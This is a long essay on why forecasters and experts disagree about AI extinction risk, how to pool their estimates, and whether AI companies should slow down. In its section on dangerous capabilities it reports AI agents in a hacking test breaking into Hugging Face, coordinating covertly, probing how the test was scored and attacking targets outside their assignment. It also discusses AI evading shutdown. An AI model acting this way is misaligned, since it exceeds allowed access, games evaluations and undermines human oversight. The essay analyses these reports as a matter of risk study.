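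The organisers couldn't reward anyone for being right about 2100, so for dates after 2030 they rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say. Participants who did this well tended to give lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of the AI experts, only five people, had a median extinction forecast of 0.24%. Hadshar thinks it plausible that people with this skill are also more accurate, in which case the lower figures would deserve more weight. But she also notes that superforecasters scored higher mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who form a fairly small social group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. Their higher scores may reflect only their familiarity with one another's views.

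### What the first results show

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. It reports that superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields, and that both groups did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters in both groups did not beat two very simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue.

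Both groups underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters were further off. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
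| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If we take these figures at face value, each outcome was two to four times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. The four outcomes were far from independent, because language models improved at many things at once, so anyone who underestimated one of these scores was likely to underestimate the rest. Four independent outcomes would together favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but these results are closer to a single surprise than to four, which favours the experts by only two to four to one.

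Experts also expected more from climate technology than superforecasters did, and their forecasts were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had predicted $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. So the AI experts may have understood something about AI that the superforecasters missed, or they may have shared a tendency among specialists to expect a lot from their own field, during a period when AI happened to progress quickly.

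These results don't directly show who is right about extinction. When the institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their views on long-run risks, the correlations were all close to zero, so the more accurate forecasters were not noticeably more or less worried than the others. This doesn't prove that accuracy is irrelevant, because the test was weak. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, so they did little to separate good forecasters from lucky ones.

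The results give a reason to think that superforecasters expected powerful AI too late, which would justify raising their estimate of the risk. In a survey after the tournament, they and the AI experts gave estimates on the assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2070, meaning AI that can cheaply do all the work people do or transforms the world as deeply. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%, though the follow-up question didn't require AI to be the cause. Someone who now expects AGI well before 2070 can therefore use the superforecasters' reasoning to reach about 1%, but needs some other argument to reach 6%.

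Since then, the superforecasters' timelines seem to have caught up with the AI experts'. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that in 2022 superforecasters gave AGI by 2050 a 20.5% chance and AI experts gave it 46%, though only five AI experts answered. In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which covers a newer panel and uses a demanding definition of AGI. The median expert thought there was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming they would, the median forecast date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

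Other researchers expect faster progress. In September 2026 the magazine Exame described a paper by more than 20 of them about how soon AI could speed up its own development. Some of their extrapolations, which they call tentative, suggest that by mid-2028 AI could automate research projects that take months. But co-authors choose one another, so their number is weak evidence of how common the view is. An earlier date also doesn't settle what such AI would do once it arrived.

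### Eight weeks of argument

Many readers of the tournament's results suspected that the participants hadn't engaged enough with one another. In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with fewer people and more time. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which brought together 11 "skeptics" (nine superforecasters and two experts) and 11 "concerned" participants (AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI). Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended some of the concerned group. Over eight weeks, participants read background material, argued online and met opponents in moderated video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

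The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The discussions caused little of even this slight convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because governments and other institutions were taking the danger more seriously. Five skeptics raised their forecasts and four lowered theirs.

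The two final medians differ by a factor of about 170, compared with eight in the tournament, and much of the difference comes from how the researchers chose participants. They looked for skeptics who had put the chance of extinction below 1% and for concerned people whom they expected to put it above 10%. That selection makes sense in a study of why people disagree, but it means that 170 is not a sound estimate of the gap between AI experts and superforecasters in general.

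Both groups could summarise the other side's best arguments well when the researchers asked, but they weighed the arguments differently. The skeptics said that many things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that most of the case for danger is theoretical. The concerned group said that nobody knows how to make powerful AI reliably pursue the aims people intend (the alignment problem), and that competing companies are tempted to be careless. They also thought that an AI with almost any goal might try to gain resources and avoid being switched off, because both would help it achieve that goal.

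Participants also looked for cruxes that people could check by 2030. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the most promising. The table gives each group's median chance that the answer would be yes, followed by its median credence in an existential catastrophe if the answer is yes and if it is no. (The medians can come from different people, so the figures in a row needn't fit together exactly.)

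| By 2030 | Concerned: chance of yes | If yes | If no | Skeptics: chance of yes | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 22.8% | 1% | 1% | 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% | 32.4% | 3% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 16.7% | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |

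The question about dangerous capabilities was one of the best for bringing the groups together, but Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning the answer would, on average, reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The skeptics could not have expected the answer to any question to raise their credence much. If someone with a credence of 0.1% thought he had more than a 10% chance of soon being above 1%, his credence should already be higher than 0.1%.

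Each group expected that, of the questions due to be resolved by 2030, it would learn most from those about whether people it already trusted had changed their minds. The skeptics wouldn't change their estimates at all if alignment researchers became much less worried. Even if the median superforecaster's estimate rose to 5%, the median skeptic's would rise only to 1%.

The groups were much closer about the distant future. The skeptics put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at 90%, and the concerned group put it at 88%. Over the next thousand years, the skeptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, to a set of bad outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population, and very low human well-being. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. Much of their apparent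 disagreement about whether AI is dangerous was therefore about timing. The agreement is only rough, since the two groups could reach similar totals by worrying about different outcomes. A forecast for the next thousand years is also even harder to check than one for this century.

### Has anyone found the dangerous capabilities?

The first question in the table is whether METR (a research organisation then called ARC Evals) or a similar group will conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI systems have all three abilities in the outside world. We can now partly check this against evidence.

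In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In an August report, METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI said in a technical report that month that on July 20, a week after the attack ended, it had identified its agents as the likely attackers. In September, The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* reported that, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model.

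These findings aren't enough to resolve the question as yes. They show AI agents breaking out of the limits people had set and cooperating in ways nobody intended. But the fact that OpenAI was slow to identify a system doesn't show that the system can resist being switched off, and neither report describes agents supporting themselves and spreading on their own. Still, the question stays open for more than four years, and the skeptics' 1% already looks much too low.

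A yes would not necessarily settle the larger dispute. By their own forecasts, the median skeptic's estimate of the risk would rise to 1%, and the median concerned participant's would be 25%. The skeptics would have been badly wrong about a question they had thought about carefully, which is a reason to trust their other forecasts less. But their own calculations don't include that reason, and someone who still trusted their judgment of what the capabilities would lead to could accept the 1% estimate.

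Rosenberg and colleagues also mention the difficulty that people may interpret the same answer differently. A skeptic may blame the Hugging Face attack on a badly built test, while a concerned person may see it as AI pursuing a goal by means nobody approved. It would help if both sides wrote down, before the next such incident, which details would count against their view.

### Why did so much discussion change so little?

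Karger and colleagues think the tournament would be puzzling if participants had been ideal Bayesian reasoners. They suggest that people unlikely to face embarrassing feedback look for evidence that confirms their views. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated other people's long-range forecasts.

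The second finding is informative because those participants were wrong about something the researchers could check. The first is weaker evidence, since someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only once it is much more capable should also make unremarkable forecasts for the next few years. A critic in *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* objects that motivated reasoning can explain the gap in either direction. Specialists may exaggerate a danger that makes their work important, but they could equally have played it down because they like the technology. Motivated reasoning therefore gives little reason to side with the superforecasters.

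Values don't seem to be the main source of disagreement. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used several language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. Optimists and pessimists differed mostly in their forecasts and in their beliefs about what causes what. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the risk is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can guarantee control of a superintelligent system, both considered extinction unacceptable and agreed about the current state of the technology. They disagreed about questions such as how fast AI will gain new abilities and whether people could recover from its failures. Podcast guests aren't a fair sample of experts, and what they say in public may not be why they believe it. But the result fits what happened in the eight-week project,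 and it means evidence could in principle settle the dispute.

The two sides in that project also started from different comparisons. The skeptics pointed out that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group pointed out that other species have often died out after a more intelligent one arrived, as large mammals did on most continents after humans came. Each side also thought the other's outcome required many things to happen together. Estimates for each step could seem moderate to the person who chose them and still lead to very different risks. If a catastrophe requires five separate failures, each with a 60% chance, it has an 8% chance of happening. If survival requires five separate successes, each with a 90% chance, the chance of catastrophe is 41%.

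The concerned group was more willing to trust arguments with many steps. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary replied that the group had little choice, because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain how it will happen, while a skeptic can just point to the past. Another reader agreed, but said that long arguments about the future are usually wrong whatever the reason for making them, and that failing to persuade forecasters with excellent records is strong evidence against the group's argument. Lewis would presumably say the same. This failure would be stronger evidence if those forecasters had a record of recognising good arguments about unprecedented technologies, and the results so far suggest that they were slow to recognise how fast AI was improving.

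### Who is an expert on this?

Someone who builds language models knows how they work, but may have thought little about whether a powerful one could kill people in remote places. A safety researcher has probably thought about that for years, but may have entered the field because the danger already seemed real. A superforecaster is good at estimating the probability of events over the next year or two. The question also involves biology, war and government, so it is what Ballantyne calls a hybridized question, and nobody specializes in all of it.

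The tournament's selection of experts is open to doubt. In *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. McCluskey hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. However, he saw only a small fraction of the participants, and the institute has said that its experts included well-published researchers from leading AI laboratories. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on preventing catastrophes. A commenter on the institute's announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the experts who stayed were unusually interested in the end of the world, their median estimate of the risk may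 be higher than their field's.

Superforecasters aren't the only people with good records. Another commenter noted that estimates of AI risk from Samotsvety, a forecasting team with excellent results, and Metaculus, a public forecasting site, were both higher than the average superforecaster's. These are only two examples, and Alexander suggests that Metaculus attracts many people who were already worried. But the higher estimates make it harder to treat 0.38% as the opinion of good forecasters in general.

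A broader survey avoids some of these problems. In 2023 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, and her colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. The median researcher gave a 5% chance of AI advances causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Other respondents, chosen at random, were asked about the same outcomes resulting from people being unable to control AI, and their median was 10%. A narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so the wording must have affected many respondents' answers. Only about 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and publishing a good paper on AI doesn't show that someone can forecast its effects.

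Wording can matter far more than this. In a survey of the public that the institute ran alongside the tournament, estimates of extinction risks were about a million times lower when people answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", than when they answered in percentages. An employee of the institute, speaking for himself, thought the format would have affected experts and superforecasters less, and that seems likely. But nobody had tested it, and even a tenfold change in their answers would be larger than the eightfold gap between the two groups' extinction forecasts.

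We also don't know how many independent opinions each group represents. Many of the concerned participants came through one foundation's contacts and had read the same authors, while superforecasters discuss forecasts with one another and tend to start from similar historical rates. Nobody has measured how closely the errors within either group are correlated. If the average correlation were 0.3, then by the formula for the effective number of opinions, the 88 superforecasters would be equivalent to 3.2 independent people and the 29 AI experts to 3.1, so the superforecasters' larger number would hardly count in their favour.

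Alexander put the chance of extinction from AI at 33% before he read the tournament's results, and he lowered his estimate to between 20% and 25% because of them. He found it hard to move further because some of the skeptics' arguments, as McCluskey reported them, struck him as poor. He learned something about the skeptics from those arguments that he couldn't have learned from their median forecasts. But he was relying on the report of one participant, McCluskey, who disagreed with the skeptics, and the eight-week project later showed that skeptics could understand the case for danger well and still reject it.

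### Pooling 20% and 0.12%

Someone who can't tell which group to believe might combine their figures, but with groups this far apart, the result depends almost entirely on the pooling rule. The table applies the three rules to the eight-week project's final medians and, for comparison, to the tournament's medians for extinction.

| Rule | 20% and 0.12% | 3% and 0.38% |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 10% | 1.7% |
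| Geometric mean of odds | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| Upco | 0.03% | 0.01% |

The arithmetic mean gives each group an even chance of having judged the evidence correctly, so the result is almost exactly half the higher figure. It would still be 10% if the skeptics had said 0.00012%. If you gave the concerned group only a 10% chance of being right, the weighted mean would be 2.1%.

The geometric mean of odds gives the skeptics much more influence. An arithmetic mean would give the same 1.7% if the concerned group had only 8% of the weight. The geometric mean also depends heavily on how small the smaller figure is. If the skeptics had said 0.00012%, the result would drop from 1.7% to 0.05%, yet few people can reliably tell such tiny probabilities apart. The lowest forecast among the skeptics rose a thousandfold during the project, from 0.0000001% to 0.0001%. It would be strange if that change, which is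 tiny in absolute terms, mattered more than everything the concerned group had said.

Upco gives a lower figure than either group because it treats a credence of 20% as evidence against catastrophe, which is clearly wrong here. Dividing Upco's odds by the groups' shared starting odds would correct this, but the groups didn't agree on where to start. A starting credence of 1% gives a corrected answer of 2.9%, while 0.1% gives 23%. Much of their argument was about whether to start from how rarely the world changes suddenly or from what happened to less intelligent species. Upco also assumes that the groups have separate evidence, but they had just spent eight weeks sharing theirs.

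Each rule therefore contains an opinion about the dispute it is supposed to resolve. The weighted arithmetic mean seems the best of them for an outsider, because you have to state how likely you think it is that the concerned group has judged the evidence correctly, and someone else can challenge your answer.

A very low estimate requires great confidence that the other side is wrong. A skeptic who thought there was even a 1% chance that 20% was the right credence would need a credence of at least 0.2%. The median skeptic ended at 0.12%, so either he thought that chance was below 0.6%, or he was stating his own impression and hadn't counted his opponents' views at all. By the same arithmetic, any crank's alarming prediction would deserve some worry unless people had good reasons to dismiss him. But the concerned group could explain the skeptics' case, and several of its members had strong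 public records on short-range forecasts. It is hard to see what would make anyone more than 99% sure that they had misjudged the evidence.

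## When does it make sense to act on a view most experts reject?

Someone can accept that most experts are probably right to dismiss a danger and still take precautions in case they are wrong, just as a homeowner can agree with her insurer that her house almost certainly won't burn down this year and still buy fire insurance. Conversely, a person may be sure that the experts are mistaken and still have good reason not to act on that view, because other people would suffer if she were wrong.

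### How likely does the harm have to be?

Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L if the harm were otherwise going to happen. If the probability of the harm is p, the precaution is worth taking when

p × L > C

The decision therefore changes at p = C/L. For p, you should use your all-things-considered credence, not your impression.

Suppose a government could spend $200 million on a safety programme that would remove one-thousandth of the risk of human extinction from AI. If we count only the eight billion people alive now, L is 8 million lives. The government could instead spend the money on malaria prevention, which saves a life for very roughly $5,000, so C is 40,000 lives. The programme is the better choice if the chance of extinction is above 40,000/8,000,000, or 0.5%.

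The table uses the three pooled estimates from the eight-week project on AI risk and treats them as chances of extinction for simplicity.

| Pooling rule | Chance of extinction | Lives the programme saves on average | Better than malaria prevention? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 10% | 800,000 | Yes |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.7% | 136,000 | Yes |
| Upco | 0.03% | 2,400 | No |

A government should fund the programme whether it accepts the 10% or the 1.7% estimate, so it doesn't need to choose between them. But the decision depends just as much on the other figures. If the programme removes only one ten-thousandth of the risk, the threshold rises to 5%, and 1.7% is no longer enough. If instead the money would otherwise go to road safety in a rich country, where saving a life may cost $10 million, it would save only 20 people. The threshold then falls to 0.00025%, and even the lowest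 estimate justifies the programme. People can therefore agree about the danger and disagree about the programme, or the other way round.

### Can a small enough chance justify anything?

Extinction would also prevent future people from being born. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated that at least 10¹⁶ more people could live if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years. If we count them all, the programme's threshold falls to about four in a billion, and almost any story about how humanity might end would justify spending $200 million.

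Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007. A stranger asks you for five dollars and says that if you refuse, he will use magic powers to kill an unimaginable number of people. You think there is one chance in 10²⁴ that he is telling the truth. But if he threatens 10³⁰ people, paying him saves a million lives on average, and if you become more doubtful, he can threaten more people. Nearly everyone agrees you should keep your money, but it is hard to explain why.

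The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised both the probabilities and the stakes in arguments about extinction. In a series of blog posts called *Exaggerating the Risks*, he argues that prominent estimates of existential risk often have little evidence behind them. One of his targets is a 2021 report by Joe Carlsmith, which multiplied credences in six claims to estimate the chance that AI would seek power and cause an existential catastrophe by 2070:

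0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Each factor in the multiplication is Carlsmith's own judgment. Thorstad objects that the report offers little support for a central idea, that AI systems with many different goals would tend to seek power over people. This objection is a good reason to distrust the 5%, but it doesn't support any particular lower number. The skeptics' 0.12% in the eight-week project was also a judgment that nobody could check.

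Thorstad's criticism of the stakes, in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), is more surprising. Suppose humanity faces the same risk of extinction, r, in every century, and each century that it survives has a value of v. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 10% a century, humanity can expect to survive only nine more centuries, not ten million. If a programme removes a fraction of this century's risk, the value of the future rises by that fraction of the value of one century, however high the risk is. Removing a thousandth of the risk is therefore worth a thousandth of a century, or about five weeks of everyone's life. The programme is worth no more to someone who thinks the danger is high than to someone who thinks it is low, because she also expects a shorter future. For the stakes to be astronomical, she has to believe that the danger is high now and will later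 fall to almost nothing. That may be true, for example if safe AI would protect people from everything else, but she needs an argument for it.

Five weeks of life for eight billion people is still 800 million years, compared with about 2.4 million for the malaria programme if each person it saves lives another 60 years. So even on Thorstad's assumptions, the AI programme looks much better than the malaria programme, as long as AI is the only danger. But if the risk from all dangers together is 10% a century, and AI contributes only 0.03 percentage points of that, removing a thousandth of AI's share is worth about 2.4 million years, the same as the malaria programme. People can then no longer choose between the programmes by pointing to the size of the future, and have to go back to arguing about the probability.

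### Discounting estimates and comparing alternatives

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed discounting estimates according to how unreliable they are. Suppose the true benefits of possible projects cluster around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and someone estimates that one project has a benefit of x. If the estimate's standard error is as large as x itself, your best guess should be

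x/(1 + x²)

The formula reduces an estimate of 1 to 0.5, an estimate of 10 to 0.1, and an estimate of 1,000 to 0.001. The mugger gains nothing by threatening more people, since a larger unsupported claim counts for less. But this result assumes that extremely good projects are almost nonexistent. If a few projects are thousands of times better than most, as vaccination campaigns may be, the formula greatly undervalues them.

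It also helps to compare rival uses of the money. Someone who counts future generations when she assesses AI safety must count them for pandemic prevention too, and perhaps for malaria prevention, since healthier countries may handle later dangers better. The stakes are then vast on both sides, so she has to compare how much each project reduces risk per dollar. Giving the mugger five dollars would do badly in that comparison, because there are many better ways to spend it on saving lives.

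A small probability also doesn't by itself make an argument a Pascal's mugging. People sensibly fasten their seat belts for trips on which their chance of dying is well below one in a million, and even 0.03% is far higher, at about one in 3,300. In the AI example, the claim that $200 million would remove a thousandth of the danger deserves the most suspicion, because no one has measured anything like that.

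### Steps that can be undone, and steps that teach you something

When the probabilities are this uncertain, it makes sense to prefer reversible steps. A company can end a delay next month if the danger turns out to be imaginary, but it can't recall a model that thousands of people have already copied. Reversible steps can still do harm, though, since ending a delay doesn't help a patient who died during it.

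A cheap investigation can also be worth paying for when the full precaution isn't, provided the answer could change what you do. One question in the eight-week project was whether evaluators will find dangerous capabilities by 2030. The median skeptic gave a yes a 1% chance, and a yes would raise his credence in catastrophe from 0.10% to 1%. If the $200 million programme could wait for the answer, he would reject it at 0.10%, but at 1% he would expect it to save 80,000 lives, which is 40,000 more than malaria prevention would save for the same money. A 1% chance of gaining 40,000 lives is worth 400 lives, which malaria prevention could save for $2 million, so he should be willing to spend up to that much on finding out.

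The median concerned participant would have had a credence of 25% after a yes and 22.8% after a no. She would fund the programme in either case, so the investigation is worth nothing to her for this decision. It could still be valuable for a more expensive precaution with a threshold of, say, 24%. So people who disagree about a danger should look for evidence that would change a real decision for one of them, as well as evidence that would bring their credences together.

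### Ten people who could each do harm

Everything so far concerns one decision-maker. A different problem arises when any one of several people can act for everybody. Suppose ten scientists could each publish the recipe for a dangerous virus. Publishing would do more harm than good, and each scientist has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding the opposite. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that all ten keep quiet is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so there is a 65% chance that someone publishes. In general, with N people who each have a chance p of making the mistake, the chance that someone acts is

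1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

This is the unilateralist's curse. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg compare it to an auction, in which the winner is likely to have overestimated what the item is worth. In the example, the most optimistic scientist decides for the group, which can lead to a mistake even though nobody is selfish or biased. If the ten scientists voted instead, the chance of a mistaken majority for publishing would be about one in 7,000. Because their errors are unrelated, most of them are unlikely to be wrong at once, but it is much more likely that at least one is wrong, and one is enough when each can act alone.

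One of their historical examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many landowners could have done this in 1859. Thomas Austin did, importing a dozen or two and reportedly saying that a few "could do little harm". The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The scientists could share their data and reasoning, which might lead them to agree, but sharing is risky if the information itself is dangerous. Or each could ask what publication would be worth if she were the most optimistic of the ten, because that is when her decision makes a difference. In their model, projects' true values and people's errors both have a standard deviation of 1. A person deciding alone should act if she estimates the value at more than 0. If two people can act, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and if four can, at least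 1.

The remaining remedy is for people to follow a law, a custom or a majority vote on whether to act, even if they still think the group is wrong. The paper's slogan for this is "comply in action, defy in thought." If a vote is impossible, each person can follow the result they would expect from one. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms until they had discussed the dangers, and they kept to this until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines in February 1975. It is less clear who should have a vote, since two of the three people who can release something may favour releasing it while millions who would live with the result are against it.

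### Which dissenters should hold back?

If everyone had followed this advice, some valuable things would never have happened. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret study of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues discuss his case and answer that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than the failures. They add that past societies may have discouraged independent action too strongly, in which case the curse did some good by offsetting that pressure. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, says that this pressure never went away. Dissenters still risk losing friends, funding and promotion, and sometimes their freedom.

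A better test is what would happen if the dissenter were wrong. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, considers a researcher whose computer search finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. She should pass it on even if most of her colleagues wouldn't, because the drug would go through years of testing before it reached patients. Entrepreneurs with unpopular ideas similarly risk mostly their own and their investors' money. Someone who writes an article against a consensus does even less harm if she is wrong, since nothing happens until she persuades other people. The unilateralist's curse therefore doesn't undermine the case for a variety of research projects.

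Armstrong thinks people should worry about the curse where those later checks are missing, which is most likely with rare disasters, weak regulation and new technologies. He says future AI combines all three. Research can also endanger people, as when experiments that make a flu virus more dangerous expose everyone to the risk of an accident. So a dissenter can argue freely for her view and test it where mistakes would do little harm, but she needs much more than her own confidence before exposing other people to a danger they can't refuse.

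The curse can also stop good things from happening. If ten countries must all ratify a beneficial treaty, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it harmful, there is a 65% chance that at least one will refuse. The most optimistic company decides the outcome when any one company can release a dangerous technology, but if any one regulator can forbid a useful technology, the decision falls to the most pessimistic regulator. Whether the curse is a reason for caution therefore depends on whether one party can take the action alone or block it alone.

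A company that stops work by itself is in neither position, because the others can carry on. An industry-wide slowdown requires nearly every company to take part, so a single company can prevent it.

### Should AI companies slow down?

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that its abilities could then grow faster than anyone could understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." They included OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

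The letter asked for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. The blogger Zvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that people with quite different views of the danger could therefore sign it. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google signed even though he thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. His position makes sense if preparing takes little effort and he might learn something that would change his mind. Because someone with his doubts could sign, the number of signatures doesn't show how many people support slowing down.

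In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and called for slower progress. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators almost the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same.

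Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports his view that every lab has the responsibility, the incentive and the ability to move at a safe pace. He expected customers to reject AI that didn't do what they intended, and companies to face serious legal and financial consequences if their models caused harm. Meta had postponed its Muse model for several months to do more safety testing. According to Mint's *Zuckerberg's 'Safety' Jibe at Rivals OpenAI & Anthropic*, he argued that a company that thinks its model is unsafe should hold it back rather than wait for its competitors to agree.

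### Probabilities and costs

Suppose that slowing AI down by a year would postpone medical advances that save a million lives a year. If we again count only people alive now, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than one in 8,000. How much of the danger it would have to remove depends on how large the danger is:

| Chance of extinction | Share of the risk that a year must remove, if the delay costs 1 million lives | If it costs 10 million lives |
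|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13% | 1.3% |
| 1.7% | 0.74% | 7.4% |
| 0.03% | 42% | More than all of it |

Someone who accepts 0.03% should oppose the delay unless it would be extremely effective, whereas at 10% even a slightly effective delay would be worth supporting. This part of the dispute is about probabilities, and it extends beyond Amodei and Zuckerberg. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, because they think slowing down isn't enough.

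Amodei says AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, so he should count delay as very harmful. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. To support a delay anyway, he must think the extra time would remove much of the risk. He says a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it to study current models. He changed his mind about how much the extra time would help, as well as about how dangerous AI is. Evaluators could test whether the time was helping by checking, after six months, which safety problems the companies had solved.

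### What will rivals do?

The last table assumes that everyone slows down. Suppose the risk is 1.7%, and that a year's delay would remove a tenth of it if rivals joined in. If they didn't, it would add a twentieth, because less careful companies would take the lead. The delay costs a million lives either way. If q is the chance that rivals join in, the delay is worthwhile, in millions of lives, when

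13.6q − 6.8(1 − q) > 1

which requires q to be above 38%. If the risk is 10%, q still has to be above 34%. So two people who disagree sixfold about the danger should make nearly the same decision, and what they most need to find out is whether the rivals will join in. (At 0.03%, no value of q is high enough.)

In Zuckerberg's view, companies don't need to coordinate if each can protect the public by holding back its own unsafe models. Meta's delay shows that a company can hold back a product by itself. But his rule leaves each company to rely on its own judgment, which is how the unilateralist's curse arises. If ten careful companies each consider whether to let AI design its successor without human involvement, the one that most underestimates the danger will go first. He could reply that each company knows its own models best, which is a fair answer when the harm falls on that company's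 customers. But fear of lawsuits is a weaker deterrent against a disaster that would cost more than any company could pay, and no deterrent against extinction. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI policy, similarly argues that markets handle the most consequential risks poorly because the companies don't bear all of the losses.

Foreign rivals are harder to predict. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips so that China doesn't overtake the United States during a slowdown. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would slow China too, partly because the American models available to Chinese companies would be less capable. If so, the United States would lose less of its lead than people fear. But the first reactions were discouraging.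 Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* says that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold China back.

Both sides also have interests to protect. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. A company that is behind has the opposite interest. Each motive is a reason to want someone else to decide, in line with the remedies for the curse, though neither shows who is right.

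In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) still rejected a full pause but called for legislation. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei described such voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. He also wanted the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, Anthropic's own waiting period was 14 days. Anthropic may have practical reasons for starting with a shorter wait, but the gap is what one would expect from a company that thinks a longer delay is worthwhile only if its rivals have to wait too.
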